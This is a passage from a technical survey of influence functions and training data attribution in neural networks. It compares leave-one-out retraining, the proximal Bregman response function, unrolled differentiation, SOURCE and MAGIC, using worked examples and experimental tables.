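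They blame the evaluation for this failure, starting with Spearman's correlation. In one example, a network trained on Iris and another trained on MNIST both had a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. The estimates followed the actual changes closely on Iris, apart from their scale, but deviated widely on MNIST. This is a fair warning about rank correlations, but it does not help their case, because it shows that estimates can be poor when the correlation is high. The fragility results are low correlations, and the estimates behind them would have to be good for the evaluation to be at fault.

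Their objection to retraining from the trained parameters is stronger. The jumps they saw in the test loss on MNIST suggest a move to a different minimum, which the influence formula does not describe. They also point out that one example's weight falls from 1/150 on Iris to 1/60,000 on MNIST, which makes its effect harder to measure. They conclude that the low correlations do not prove that influence functions are uninformative, though they could not establish where or why the validation procedure fails. The accuracy of the estimates on large networks therefore remains unknown.

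Bae and colleagues go further and argue that the estimates measure something other than the effect of retraining. They also found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the discrepancy. In their tests, the linear approximation was more accurate for wider networks, as theory predicts for very wide ones. This makes it doubtful that width itself caused the decline on Iris, at least by making the linear approximation less accurate.

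### When retraining disagrees with itself

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested the yardstick directly. They trained small convolutional networks with weight decay on 1,000 MNIST images of 0s and 1s. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image by leave-one-out retraining and by several cheaper methods. They then repeated the process with different initial weights, a different order of training data or a different batch size, and compared the two sets of scores. The table gives the average Spearman correlations:

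| What changed between runs | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Gradient products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Order of training data | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Batch size | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Leave-one-out scores from one run barely predicted those from another. Influence scores were just as unstable, even though Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the damped Hessian exactly. They also noticed that small changes in the damping greatly altered the scores. Gradient products were much more stable.

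These correlations do not show that each retraining result is pure noise. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial weights before and after each removal, so a training image might have a real effect that differs from one network to another. An influence estimate could in principle predict the effect on the network it was computed from. But their networks were 95% to 100% accurate, so removing any one image probably had little effect, and small numerical differences could easily have dominated the scores.

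Averaging should bring out whatever the networks have in common. Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over 20 others. For leave-one-out retraining, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.60, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.05 to 0.13. A few images therefore had large effects that recurred across networks, while the ranking of the rest remained mostly random. For influence functions, both correlations stayed at about zero.

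Near-singular Hessians could explain why averaging failed. As in the four-parameter example, a damped eigenvalue very close to zero can produce a huge component. If a few of the 20 networks have such an eigenvalue, their scores can outweigh the others in the average. A second set of 20 networks would have different outliers. Much stronger damping would make the scores more stable, but it would bring them closer to plain gradient products.

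A score can be stable between runs without being useful. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also added a small visual trigger to 100 training images, gave them the wrong label, and tested whether each method identified those images as the reason for similar errors on test images. With scores averaged over 20 networks, every method they tested succeeded on MNIST. On a set of handwritten letters, influence functions failed, and so did gradient products, which were much more stable between runs.

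### Flat validation minima

In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the error to the step that converts the predicted change in the parameters into a change in validation loss. This step uses a linear approximation, which they argue is inaccurate when the validation loss is sharply curved, even if the predicted parameters are exactly right. In their view, most work on the inverse Hessian targets the wrong step, because it tries to improve the predicted change in the parameters.

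Ye and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labelling errors made by people. Each method ranked the training images, with those most likely to be mislabelled at the top. The rankings were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing scores 50%. On the noisiest labels, LiSSA and TracIn both scored 65.7%. TracIn compares gradients at several points during training and uses no Hessian. Both methods did better earlier in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Since TracIn did no better without inverting a Hessian, Ye and colleagues conclude that errors in the inverse are not the main problem. The two methods might still fail for different reasons, and detecting mislabelled images is a less demanding test of the inverse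 than predicting the results of retraining.

They support the argument with a bound on how often an estimate has the wrong sign:

probability of a wrong sign ≤ exp(−2μ²/R²)

Here μ measures how far the average estimates for helpful and harmful examples are from zero, and R is the highest validation loss within a certain distance of the current parameters. A flatter minimum lowers R and therefore the bound. But the bound is informative only if μ is large relative to R. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, μ must be more than 1.2 times R. If μ is a tenth of R, the bound is 98%.

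Their method continues training the network on a clean validation set, using an optimiser that looks for flat minima. The standard influence function breaks down at such a point, with an AUC of 41.5%. This is to be expected, because the average validation gradient is close to zero at a minimum of the validation loss, and the standard score is a product with that gradient. Ye and colleagues therefore replace the score of a training example with gradient g by

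gᵀ H_val⁻¹ g

where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. This raised the AUC to 96.5%. Most of the improvement came from the new score and the training on clean data. Flatness itself added little to detection, since an ordinary validation minimum already gave 95.9%. It helped more when the task was to choose the correct label on CIFAR-100N, where accuracy rose from 58% to 71%.

The new score is never negative if H_val is positive definite, so it cannot be used to predict whether removing an example would raise or lower the loss. It is large for examples whose labels differ from the predictions of a model trained on clean data, so it is well suited to finding labeling mistakes. It also describes a different model from the one SGD produced, much as weight decay does.

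*Distill on a Diet* (2026), a paper on choosing data for training smaller models, credits Ye and colleagues with closing the gap between estimated and true influence without a precise inverse. Their method needs only a diagonal approximation, which saves considerable computation by keeping one curvature value per parameter. But their evidence comes from finding mislabelled images, correcting labels and matching generated text or images to training examples of the same class. A method can do well on all of these without predicting the effect of removing an example, which is the prediction that failed in the tests on large networks.

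## Five reasons influence estimates differ from retraining

Influence estimates may correlate poorly with retraining because the solver failed, or because they accurately estimate something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues separated the causes by going from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measuring how much the network's outputs changed at each step. Most of the difference came from the first three steps, which change the target of the estimate. The last two steps, which only approximate that target, added little. They therefore call the first three differences "gaps" and the last two "errors".

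### From retraining to the estimate

As before, J is the average training loss, z the removed example, ε its weight of 1/n, and θ₀ the parameters where training stopped. Retraining from scratch minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ), starting from random weights. Each row of the table makes one further change:

| Step | Objective | What the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from θ₀ | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) | The assumption that every start leads to the same minimum |
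| 2. Add damping | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² | The assumption that the Hessian is positive definite |
| 3. Replace J | Average Bregman divergence − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² | The assumption that training reached a minimum |
| 4. Linearise | ½δᵀGδ − ε∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖², with δ = θ − θ₀ | The network's nonlinearity and the removed example's curvature |
| 5. Use LiSSA | The same | The exact solution |

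A linear model with two weights shows why the starting point of retraining matters. Let the output be ax₁ + bx₂, and let the training examples A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1) both have the target 2. Training on both gives a = 2 and b = 0. Without A, any weights with a + b = 2 fit the data perfectly. Retraining from the weights (2, 0) changes nothing, so the prediction for A stays at 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) stops at the nearest solution, (1, 1), where the prediction for A is 1. Because A's gradient is zero once the model fits A, the influence formula predicts no change, which matches retraining from (2, 0).

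The second step adds damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. Stopping training early has a similar effect, so Bae and colleagues suggest that the damped objective resembles a retraining run of limited length.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If training stopped early, θ₀ does not minimise J, and further training moves the parameters even when no example is missing. Bae and colleagues consider this movement a nuisance, so their third step replaces J with an objective that θ₀ does minimise. Write ℓᵢ(y) for the loss on example i as a function of the network's output y, and y₀ for the output at θ₀. The Bregman divergence between the two outputs is

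Bᵢ(y, y₀) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ∇ℓᵢ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀)

The divergence is the height of the loss at y above its tangent at y₀. It is zero at y = y₀ and, if the loss is convex in the outputs, never negative.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives, for each ε, the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × (B₁ + … + Bₙ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where each Bᵢ compares the outputs at θ with those at θ₀. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set. The second favours a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises distance from the old parameters. At ε = 0 only the first and third terms remain. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, both are non-negative everywhere and zero at θ₀. The trained parameters are therefore a minimum of this objective even if training was far from finished.

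For squared error, the Bregman divergence is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. In both cases, the network's old predictions replace the training labels. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.7. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.36 to 0.22, so ordinary training would continue in that direction, but it raises the Bregman divergence from 0 to 0.03.

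### Why the linear form gives the damped Gauss-Newton estimate

The fourth step makes three approximations. It treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so that a parameter change δ changes the outputs on example i by Dᵢδ, where Dᵢ is the matrix of first derivatives. It expands the loss to second order in the outputs. The constant and the slope cancel against the last two terms of the Bregman divergence, which leaves

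½ (Dᵢδ)ᵀ Cᵢ (Dᵢδ)

where Cᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The average over the training set is ½δᵀGδ, with G the Gauss-Newton matrix. Finally, the step replaces the loss on the removed example by its slope at θ₀. Setting the gradient of the resulting objective to zero gives

(G + λI) δ = ε ∇L(z, θ₀)

and with ε = 1/n the solution is

δ = (1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

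which is the damped Gauss-Newton estimate. The derivation never assumes that the gradient of J is zero at θ₀.

G is exact for the PBRF, although it is usually introduced as an approximation to the Hessian. The second derivative of the first term is G plus the curvature of the network multiplied by the slope of the divergence with respect to the outputs. That slope is zero at y₀, so only G remains. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on steering language models through their activations, therefore describes the damped estimate as the exact influence for a different objective.

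Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, handle the leftover gradient differently, by looking for parameters where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as J has at θ₀. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, there is exactly one such point near θ₀ for small ε, and the usual formula with H gives its direction from θ₀. This amounts to subtracting a constant slope from J in parameter space, whereas the PBRF subtracts it in output space and so leads to G. The choice between H and G matters in practice because H can have large negative eigenvalues. In one of their ResNets the most negative was about −5, and the damping, of the order of 10⁻⁴, was too small to offset it.

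The proof does not require a convex loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) likewise calls it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. If the loss has several strict local minima, the formula predicts how the current one moves, but Schioppa and colleagues warn that retraining may not end at the predicted point.

### The five steps in one small example

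This example reuses the earlier task of fitting one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training stops at θ₀ = 3, short of the minimum at 4, and the 10 is removed. The table gives the change in θ from θ₀ for three values of λ. The last row uses three full-data LiSSA steps with α = 0.4.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, from any start | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| With damping | −1 | −0.75 | −0.43 |
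| PBRF | −2.33 | −1.75 | −1 |
| Linearised PBRF | −1.75 | −1.4 | −0.88 |
| LiSSA | −1.37 | −1.23 | −0.87 |

The loss is convex, so the starting point makes no difference. Retraining changes θ by −1, because finishing the training raises θ by 1 and removing the 10 lowers it by 2. The PBRF leaves out the increase from finishing the training. With λ = 0 it gives −2.33 instead of −2, because the gradient of the removed point is larger at θ₀ than at the minimum. Linearising then shrinks the change, since G still includes the removed point's curvature.

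The size of each gap depends on the order of the steps. At λ = 0.25, the damping gap is 0.25 and the non-convergence gap is 1, but taking the Bregman step first would make them 0.58 and 1.33. The split between the first three gaps in a neural network is therefore partly a matter of convention, though their separation from the two errors is not.

### The experiments

Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full training set, picked 20 training examples at random, and carried out every step for each one. They retrained from scratch with the original run's initial weights and batch order, then continued for half as long again. The runs from θ₀ also lasted half as long as the original training. The final estimates used LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix and λ = 0.001, or 0.01 for a transformer.

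They measured each gap or error as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The table gives a selection:

| Network and data | Warm start | Damping | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ReLU network, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ReLU network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
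| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the networks differ in the kind and number of their outputs. Within each row, the gaps are mostly far larger than the errors. The transformer, a two-layer language model, is the least clear case, because its linearisation error is about a sixth of its damping gap and Bae and colleagues report no correlations for it. It is also the only language model in the study, so the evidence is weakest for language models.

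The linearisation errors elsewhere are small partly because of the design. Removing one image from a tenth of MNIST changes the objective by about one part in 6,000, and the penalties keep the network near θ₀. For the same reasons, few ReLUs probably crossed their kinks, which would explain why the missing curvature there did little harm here. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data, the linearisation error rose sharply, and so did the warm-start gap.

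They then compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones on MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation:

| Compared with | ReLU network | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55, 0.01 | −0.19, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Retraining from θ₀ | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.02, 0.09 |
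| PBRF | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.76 |

The ReLU network is a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It has about 1.9 million parameters, several hundred for every training image. Its estimates have a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, but the Spearman correlation is 0.01, so a few extreme points probably produced the negative value. The −0.55 therefore does not mean that the estimates had the wrong sign. An appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same network. With only 20 deletions, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and most of the correlations with retraining are smaller than that.

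Choosing training images at random also made the comparison harder than Koh and Liang's, which used the 100 images with the largest predicted effects. Most random deletions have such small effects that training noise can hide them. The PBRF runs are less affected by this noise because they start at a minimum of their own objective. Their correlations are high for all five networks, but the Spearman correlation of 0.52 for LeNet shows that the estimates can match the largest effects and still rank many of the others incorrectly.

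The AlexNet results are some evidence for the decomposition. AlexNet's damping and non-convergence gaps are small, so retraining from θ₀ should come close to the PBRF, and its correlation with this retraining is the highest of the five.

Influence estimates correlated with the PBRF whether they used the Gauss-Newton matrix G or the full Hessian, though using G helped. For four ReLU networks on small regression and image datasets, the Pearson correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98 with G and between 0.85 and 0.98 with the full Hessian. The Spearman correlation was at least 0.91 with G and between 0.71 and 0.88 with the full Hessian.

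### A check with the ordinary training loss

The PBRF removes the effect of longer training by changing the loss. Bae and colleagues also tried removing it by subtraction. They continued training twice from θ₀, once with the example and once without it, and added the difference in parameters to θ₀. The table gives the Pearson correlations with estimates that used the full Hessian:

| Data | One run from θ₀ | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
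|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This test is better evidence than the PBRF results that the estimates are informative about real training, because both runs minimise the ordinary loss. It also confirms that much of the mismatch came from training for longer. Subtracting the same number from every change in test loss would not change the correlation, so something else must explain the improvement. One likely reason is that the test loss is measured close to θ₀, where the influence formula takes its gradient. Variation common to both runs may also cancel. However, the test covers only four small ReLU networks, none of them convolutional.

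Wei and colleagues developed the same idea into their own standard for comparison, which is further training averaged over random seeds. They object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective chosen to be close to influence functions. The estimates matched the averaged results of further training much less well on their larger image and text models than on tabular data. The encouraging results for subtraction may therefore not extend far beyond small networks.

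### What more damping does

Bae and colleagues varied the damping strength λ from 0.000001 to 0.5 in the ReLU network on MNIST. A larger λ lowered the solver error, as expected from the smaller condition number. It also lowered the linearisation error by keeping the parameters closer to θ₀, but it widened the damping gap.

The one-number example follows the same pattern. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the solver error falls from 0.38 to 0.01 and the linearisation error from 0.58 to 0.13, while the damping gap rises from 0 to 0.57. At λ = 1 the estimate is close to the PBRF, but the PBRF gives only half the true effect of removal, which is −2.

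A user therefore cannot choose λ by checking agreement with the PBRF. When λ is very large, both the PBRF and the estimate approach a multiple of the plain gradient, so they agree almost perfectly without using any curvature. Choosing λ requires an outside standard, such as further training or success on a practical task.

Differences in damping can also look like differences between solvers. Koh and Liang reported more accurate results with LiSSA than with conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced this to their software, which used different damping strengths for the two methods.

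The stated λ may not have been the main source of damping in these experiments. For the ReLU networks, LiSSA ran for 5,000 steps with a step size between 1/500 and 1/10. By the earlier rule of 1/(αJ), stopping there adds damping between 0.002 and 0.1, at least twice the stated 0.001. The PBRF runs also stopped after a fixed number of epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate, so they had some implicit damping too. The close match shows that the two truncated calculations agree, but both may still differ from the exact solution for λ = 0.001 in the flattest directions.

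According to the LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, Roger Grosse, one of the paper's authors, found that the exact value of λ made little difference to the result. This may be because stopping early already provides most of the damping, so reducing λ further would change little.

### The disagreement about depth

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* linked depth to less accurate estimates, but Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and their five components. They tested ReLU networks with 1 to 15 layers of 1,024 units on MNIST.

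Both findings can be true because Basu and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked the effects of removing influential examples, while Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs. The ranking can get worse while those distances stay the same, if the effects of removal shrink. Bae and colleagues also chose a new learning rate for every depth, which may have prevented some of the problems that deeper networks have when the settings stay fixed. Their result makes it unlikely that depth alone breaks the linear approximation, but it does not show that estimates predict retraining equally well at every depth.

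### When the PBRF is the right target

For testing a solver, the PBRF is a better target than retraining. It is well defined even when the network has not finished training, and a poor match with the influence estimate points to error in the linearisation or the solver. Later papers have adopted it for this reason. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares estimates for groups of examples with the nonlinear PBRF instead of retraining. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the PBRF to adding or deleting edges in a graph.

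The damped Gauss-Newton estimate is the derivative of the PBRF, so the two must agree when the change is small enough and the solver is accurate. This agreement does not show that the PBRF describes the change that a user studying the training data cares about.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is well suited to finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST images and ranked all the images by each one's effect on its own loss. With PBRF scores, the top 20% of images contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence estimates were also effective. They compared these rankings only with inspecting images at random, so a simpler rule, such as checking the images with the highest loss, might have done as well.

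The PBRF is less suited to showing what a model would have been like if it had never seen an example, because it starts from a network that has already learned from the example and then raises the loss on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that this is very different from never having learned it. In the two-weight model, the PBRF leaves the prediction for A at 2, and only retraining from scratch shows that the model needed A to make that prediction. Someone investigating whether a model memorised a document, or what a dataset contributed to it, would want the retraining result. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish an example's contribution to training from the finished model's sensitivity to it. They argue that sensitivity is the more sensible thing to measure if only the finished model is available.

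Even as a measure of sensitivity, an influence estimate may be accurate only briefly. Schioppa and colleagues continued training a ResNet and the language model BERT after slightly reducing the weight of one example at a time. They kept the batch order and all other random choices fixed. For BERT, influence scores correlated well with the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and also declined. Small differences between the runs grew roughly exponentially. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict changes in loss over only a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that some mismatch with retraining is therefore unavoidable.

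They found that influence estimates can help correct wrong predictions within this limit. They relabelled the training examples that most supported a wrong prediction and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples of the same class, but with the ResNet the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the damped Gauss-Newton estimate to models with up to 52 billion parameters and tested its calculations against the PBRF. The paper leaves open how well the PBRF captures the training effects of interest. According to the paper, the PBRF probably misses large nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of the network's representations. The PBRF's objective keeps the finished model near its present predictions,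 so it cannot reproduce these changes, which happen during training.

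## Following the path of SGD when training stops early

The PBRF deals with unfinished training by replacing the loss with an objective that the stopped network already minimises, whereas unrolled differentiation keeps the original loss and training run. It treats the SGD updates as one long calculation that produces the final parameters, and differentiates those parameters with respect to the weight of one training example. This does not require the parameters to be at a minimum, so early stopping does not create a non-convergence gap.

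### A recursion for the effect of one example

Suppose SGD uses a learning rate η and batches of B examples. In every batch that contains the example z, take away a fraction φ of its weight, so that φ = 0 is the original run and φ = 1 removes z completely. Write rₜ for the rate at which the parameters θₜ change with φ, measured at φ = 0. Differentiating the SGD update gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) cₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)

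where Hₜ is the Hessian of batch t and cₜ is the number of times z appears in that batch. The response r starts at zero and receives a push each time SGD uses z. Every later update then multiplies the earlier pushes by I − ηHₜ, which shrinks them quickly in steep directions and hardly at all in flat ones. The final value of r is a first-order estimate of how removing z would change the trained parameters.

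The same recursion can measure the effect of a single use of z. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Hara and colleagues introduced this version for SGD in 2019, and others later stressed that one example can have different effects at different points in training. An influence function cannot separate these effects because it uses only the final parameters.

### The truncated series and the flat directions

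Now let the Hessian be a constant H and the gradient of z a constant g. A random batch contains z B/n times on average, so the average push is (η/n)g. After K steps, the response is

(η/n) × (g + (I − ηH)g + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹g)

This is LiSSA's series, with the learning rate in place of α and the number of training steps in place of J. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, it multiplies the component of g by

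(1/n) × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ)/h

If every eigenvalue of H lies between 0 and 2/η, the power (I − ηH)ᴷ vanishes as K grows, and the response tends to the usual influence formula, (1/n)H⁻¹g. At a finite K, the response is roughly that formula with damping of 1/(ηK).

Stopping LiSSA early gives the wrong solution to the linear system, but the truncated result is correct for a training run that also stopped early. In the four-parameter example, 5,000 LiSSA steps gave 39.3 and 56.8 in the two flattest directions instead of 100 and −200. But 39.3 and 56.8 would be correct if training had consisted of 5,000 gradient descent steps on that quadratic with a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradient of z had stayed constant.

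Where h is much smaller than 1/(ηK), the response is about ηK/n times the gradient, whatever the exact curvature. Training has barely moved the parameters along such a direction, so removing an example changes them little there.

A model with two weights shows the size of the effect. Let the output be ax₁ + bx₂ and let there be 100 training examples, all with the target 1. The first 99 have the input (1, 0) and the last has (0, 1). Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on the average of half the squared error uses η = 1. The curvature is 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. Only the last example moves b, so b would stay at zero without it. The table gives the change in b after removing that example:

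| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −0.096 | −0.395 | −0.993 |
| Influence formula, no damping | −0.904 | −0.605 | −0.007 |
| Influence formula, λ = 1/(ηK) | −0.082 | −0.202 | −0.005 |
| Unrolled differentiation | −0.091 | −0.306 | −0.033 |

After 10 steps, the undamped formula predicts a change more than nine times as large as the total distance b has moved. Damping of 1/(ηK) removes most of this error, and unrolling removes nearly all of it. After 500 steps, all three estimates fail. The model has almost fitted the example, so the example's gradient is close to zero, but the example supplies all the curvature in its direction. Removing it is too large a change for a first-order estimate, and unrolling is still first-order even though it corrects for early stopping.

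### SOURCE

Working backwards through the updates requires the parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, replaces the individual steps with averages over a few segments of training. Within each segment it treats the Hessian and the gradient of z as having constant means, H̄ and ḡ, which it estimates from saved checkpoints. It also treats different steps as statistically independent. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, the calculation has two parts:

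1. Multiply the response from earlier segments by exp(−ηKH̄).
2. Add the segment's own contribution, (1/n)(I − exp(−ηKH̄))H̄⁻¹ḡ.

The matrix exponential approximates (I − ηH̄)ᴷ and acts on each eigenvalue separately. In the four-parameter example with ηK = 50, a later segment would erase earlier effects in the two steepest directions, keep 61% of them where h = 0.01, and amplify them by 28% where h = −0.005. SOURCE avoids this amplification by using EK-FAC, an approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues.

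With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), so users can calculate λ instead of tuning it by hand. Adam needs a different λ for each parameter. If P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's step scalings, the damped matrix becomes H̄ + λP⁻¹, so parameters that take larger steps get less damping. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) suggests that such details matter, because it identifies a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure as the dominant error in methods of this kind. It also derives a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, which ranks examples more accurately at lower learning rates and for steps near the end of training.

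The assumption of constant means can also fail. For the two-weight model, treating training as one segment gives −0.091 after 10 steps and −0.311 after 50, both close to exact unrolling. After 500 steps it gives −0.197, while exact unrolling gives −0.033. By then the size of the example's gradient has fallen from 1 to less than 0.01, so the average is a poor approximation of it. The single-segment value is closer to the actual change only by coincidence.

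To test SOURCE on networks that had not converged, Bae, Lin and colleagues changed 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST and 30% of the targets in Concrete, a small regression dataset. They trained each network for only three epochs and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on random halves of the data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both tasks, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE did best, and even with one trained model it usually beat the other methods averaged over ten models.

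Part of this advantage may come from damping. The influence functions used λ = 10⁻⁸, which is almost no damping. For the FashionMNIST network, the formula 1/(ηK) gives about 0.035 when η is the effective learning rate, which momentum makes ten times the stated one. Running the influence functions with that value would show how much the separate segments add.

The results for linear models are clearer because the curvature changes less during training, and in linear regression it doesn't change at all. With one segment, SOURCE still beat influence functions after three epochs of linear or logistic regression, and the gap narrowed as training continued. At the exact minimum, influence functions had a high LDS even when only a single example was removed.

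SOURCE also did better on a FashionMNIST network trained for 20 epochs. The table gives its LDS and those of several other methods:

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA unrolls training but sets every Hessian to zero, so its low score is evidence that curvature matters. SOURCE did not always lead, since another method scored higher with ten models on CIFAR-10.

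With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence estimate that uses EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each of three segments halves the computation. Both versions need checkpoints and learning rates from the original run, which users of a published model may not have. Wang and colleagues later used a more accurate solver in SOURCE.

### MAGIC and exact differentiation

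*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through training exactly, without averaging over segments. It fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the same dataset always produces the same model. Starting from the loss on one test example, it works backwards through the updates and computes a score for every training example. It recomputes most intermediate states instead of storing them, so T training steps require on the order of T log T steps of computation, but memory for only about log T states.

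They tested the scores by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, its LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. Its LDS fell as the removed share rose to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

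The test had no random variation between runs, so such variation cannot explain the existing methods' low scores here. Those methods may still predict the average over many runs better than they predict a single run. A single run's outcome can depend on details of its path that can't be determined from the final parameters.

Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took about 15 minutes on a single GPU, which is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while for TRAK and EK-FAC it stays roughly constant. Scoring the 50 test images in the experiment took as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs.

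MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. When small differences between runs grow exponentially, as Schioppa and colleagues observed, an exact derivative is accurate only for very small changes to the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom added a constant inside Adam's square root to keep the derivatives from growing too large. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

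### When SGD leads to the inverse Hessian

On a fixed quadratic, the response tends to the influence formula. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for SGD on a non-convex loss. If SGD converges to local minima, then under six assumptions the response converges, with probability 1, to

H⁺∇L(z, θ) + a component in the directions of zero curvature

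up to the factor 1/n. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The extra component depends on the path that SGD took, and the theorem does not say that it settles down. If SGD converges to a saddle point instead, the response is expected to diverge. The table lists the assumptions and how they fare in ordinary training:

| Assumption | Ordinary training |
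|---|---|
| The Hessian and the gradient of z are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, so they cannot change arbitrarily fast | ReLU kinks break this |
| The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum | A constant rate breaks the second part, and every finite run breaks the first |
| The parameters and the response stay bounded | Cross-entropy without weight decay can break this, because the weights can keep growing |
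| At each minimum, the gradient of z has no component in directions of zero curvature | True if the gradient of z is zero there, but not guaranteed otherwise |
| Across the minima, the nonzero eigenvalues stay above some positive limit | Hard to verify, and the limit may be tiny |
| Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges uniformly, and fast enough | Hard to verify for a large network |

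The theorem also applies to plain SGD with independently drawn batches, but most training programs shuffle the data once per epoch, and many use momentum or Adam.

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, which is the most serious obstacle to applying it to a network that stopped early. The response in a direction with curvature h takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle, which is ten million steps when η = 0.01 and h = 0.00001. A run of ordinary length may therefore reach the limit in its steep directions but remain far from it in the flat ones, where the undamped formula gives the largest values.

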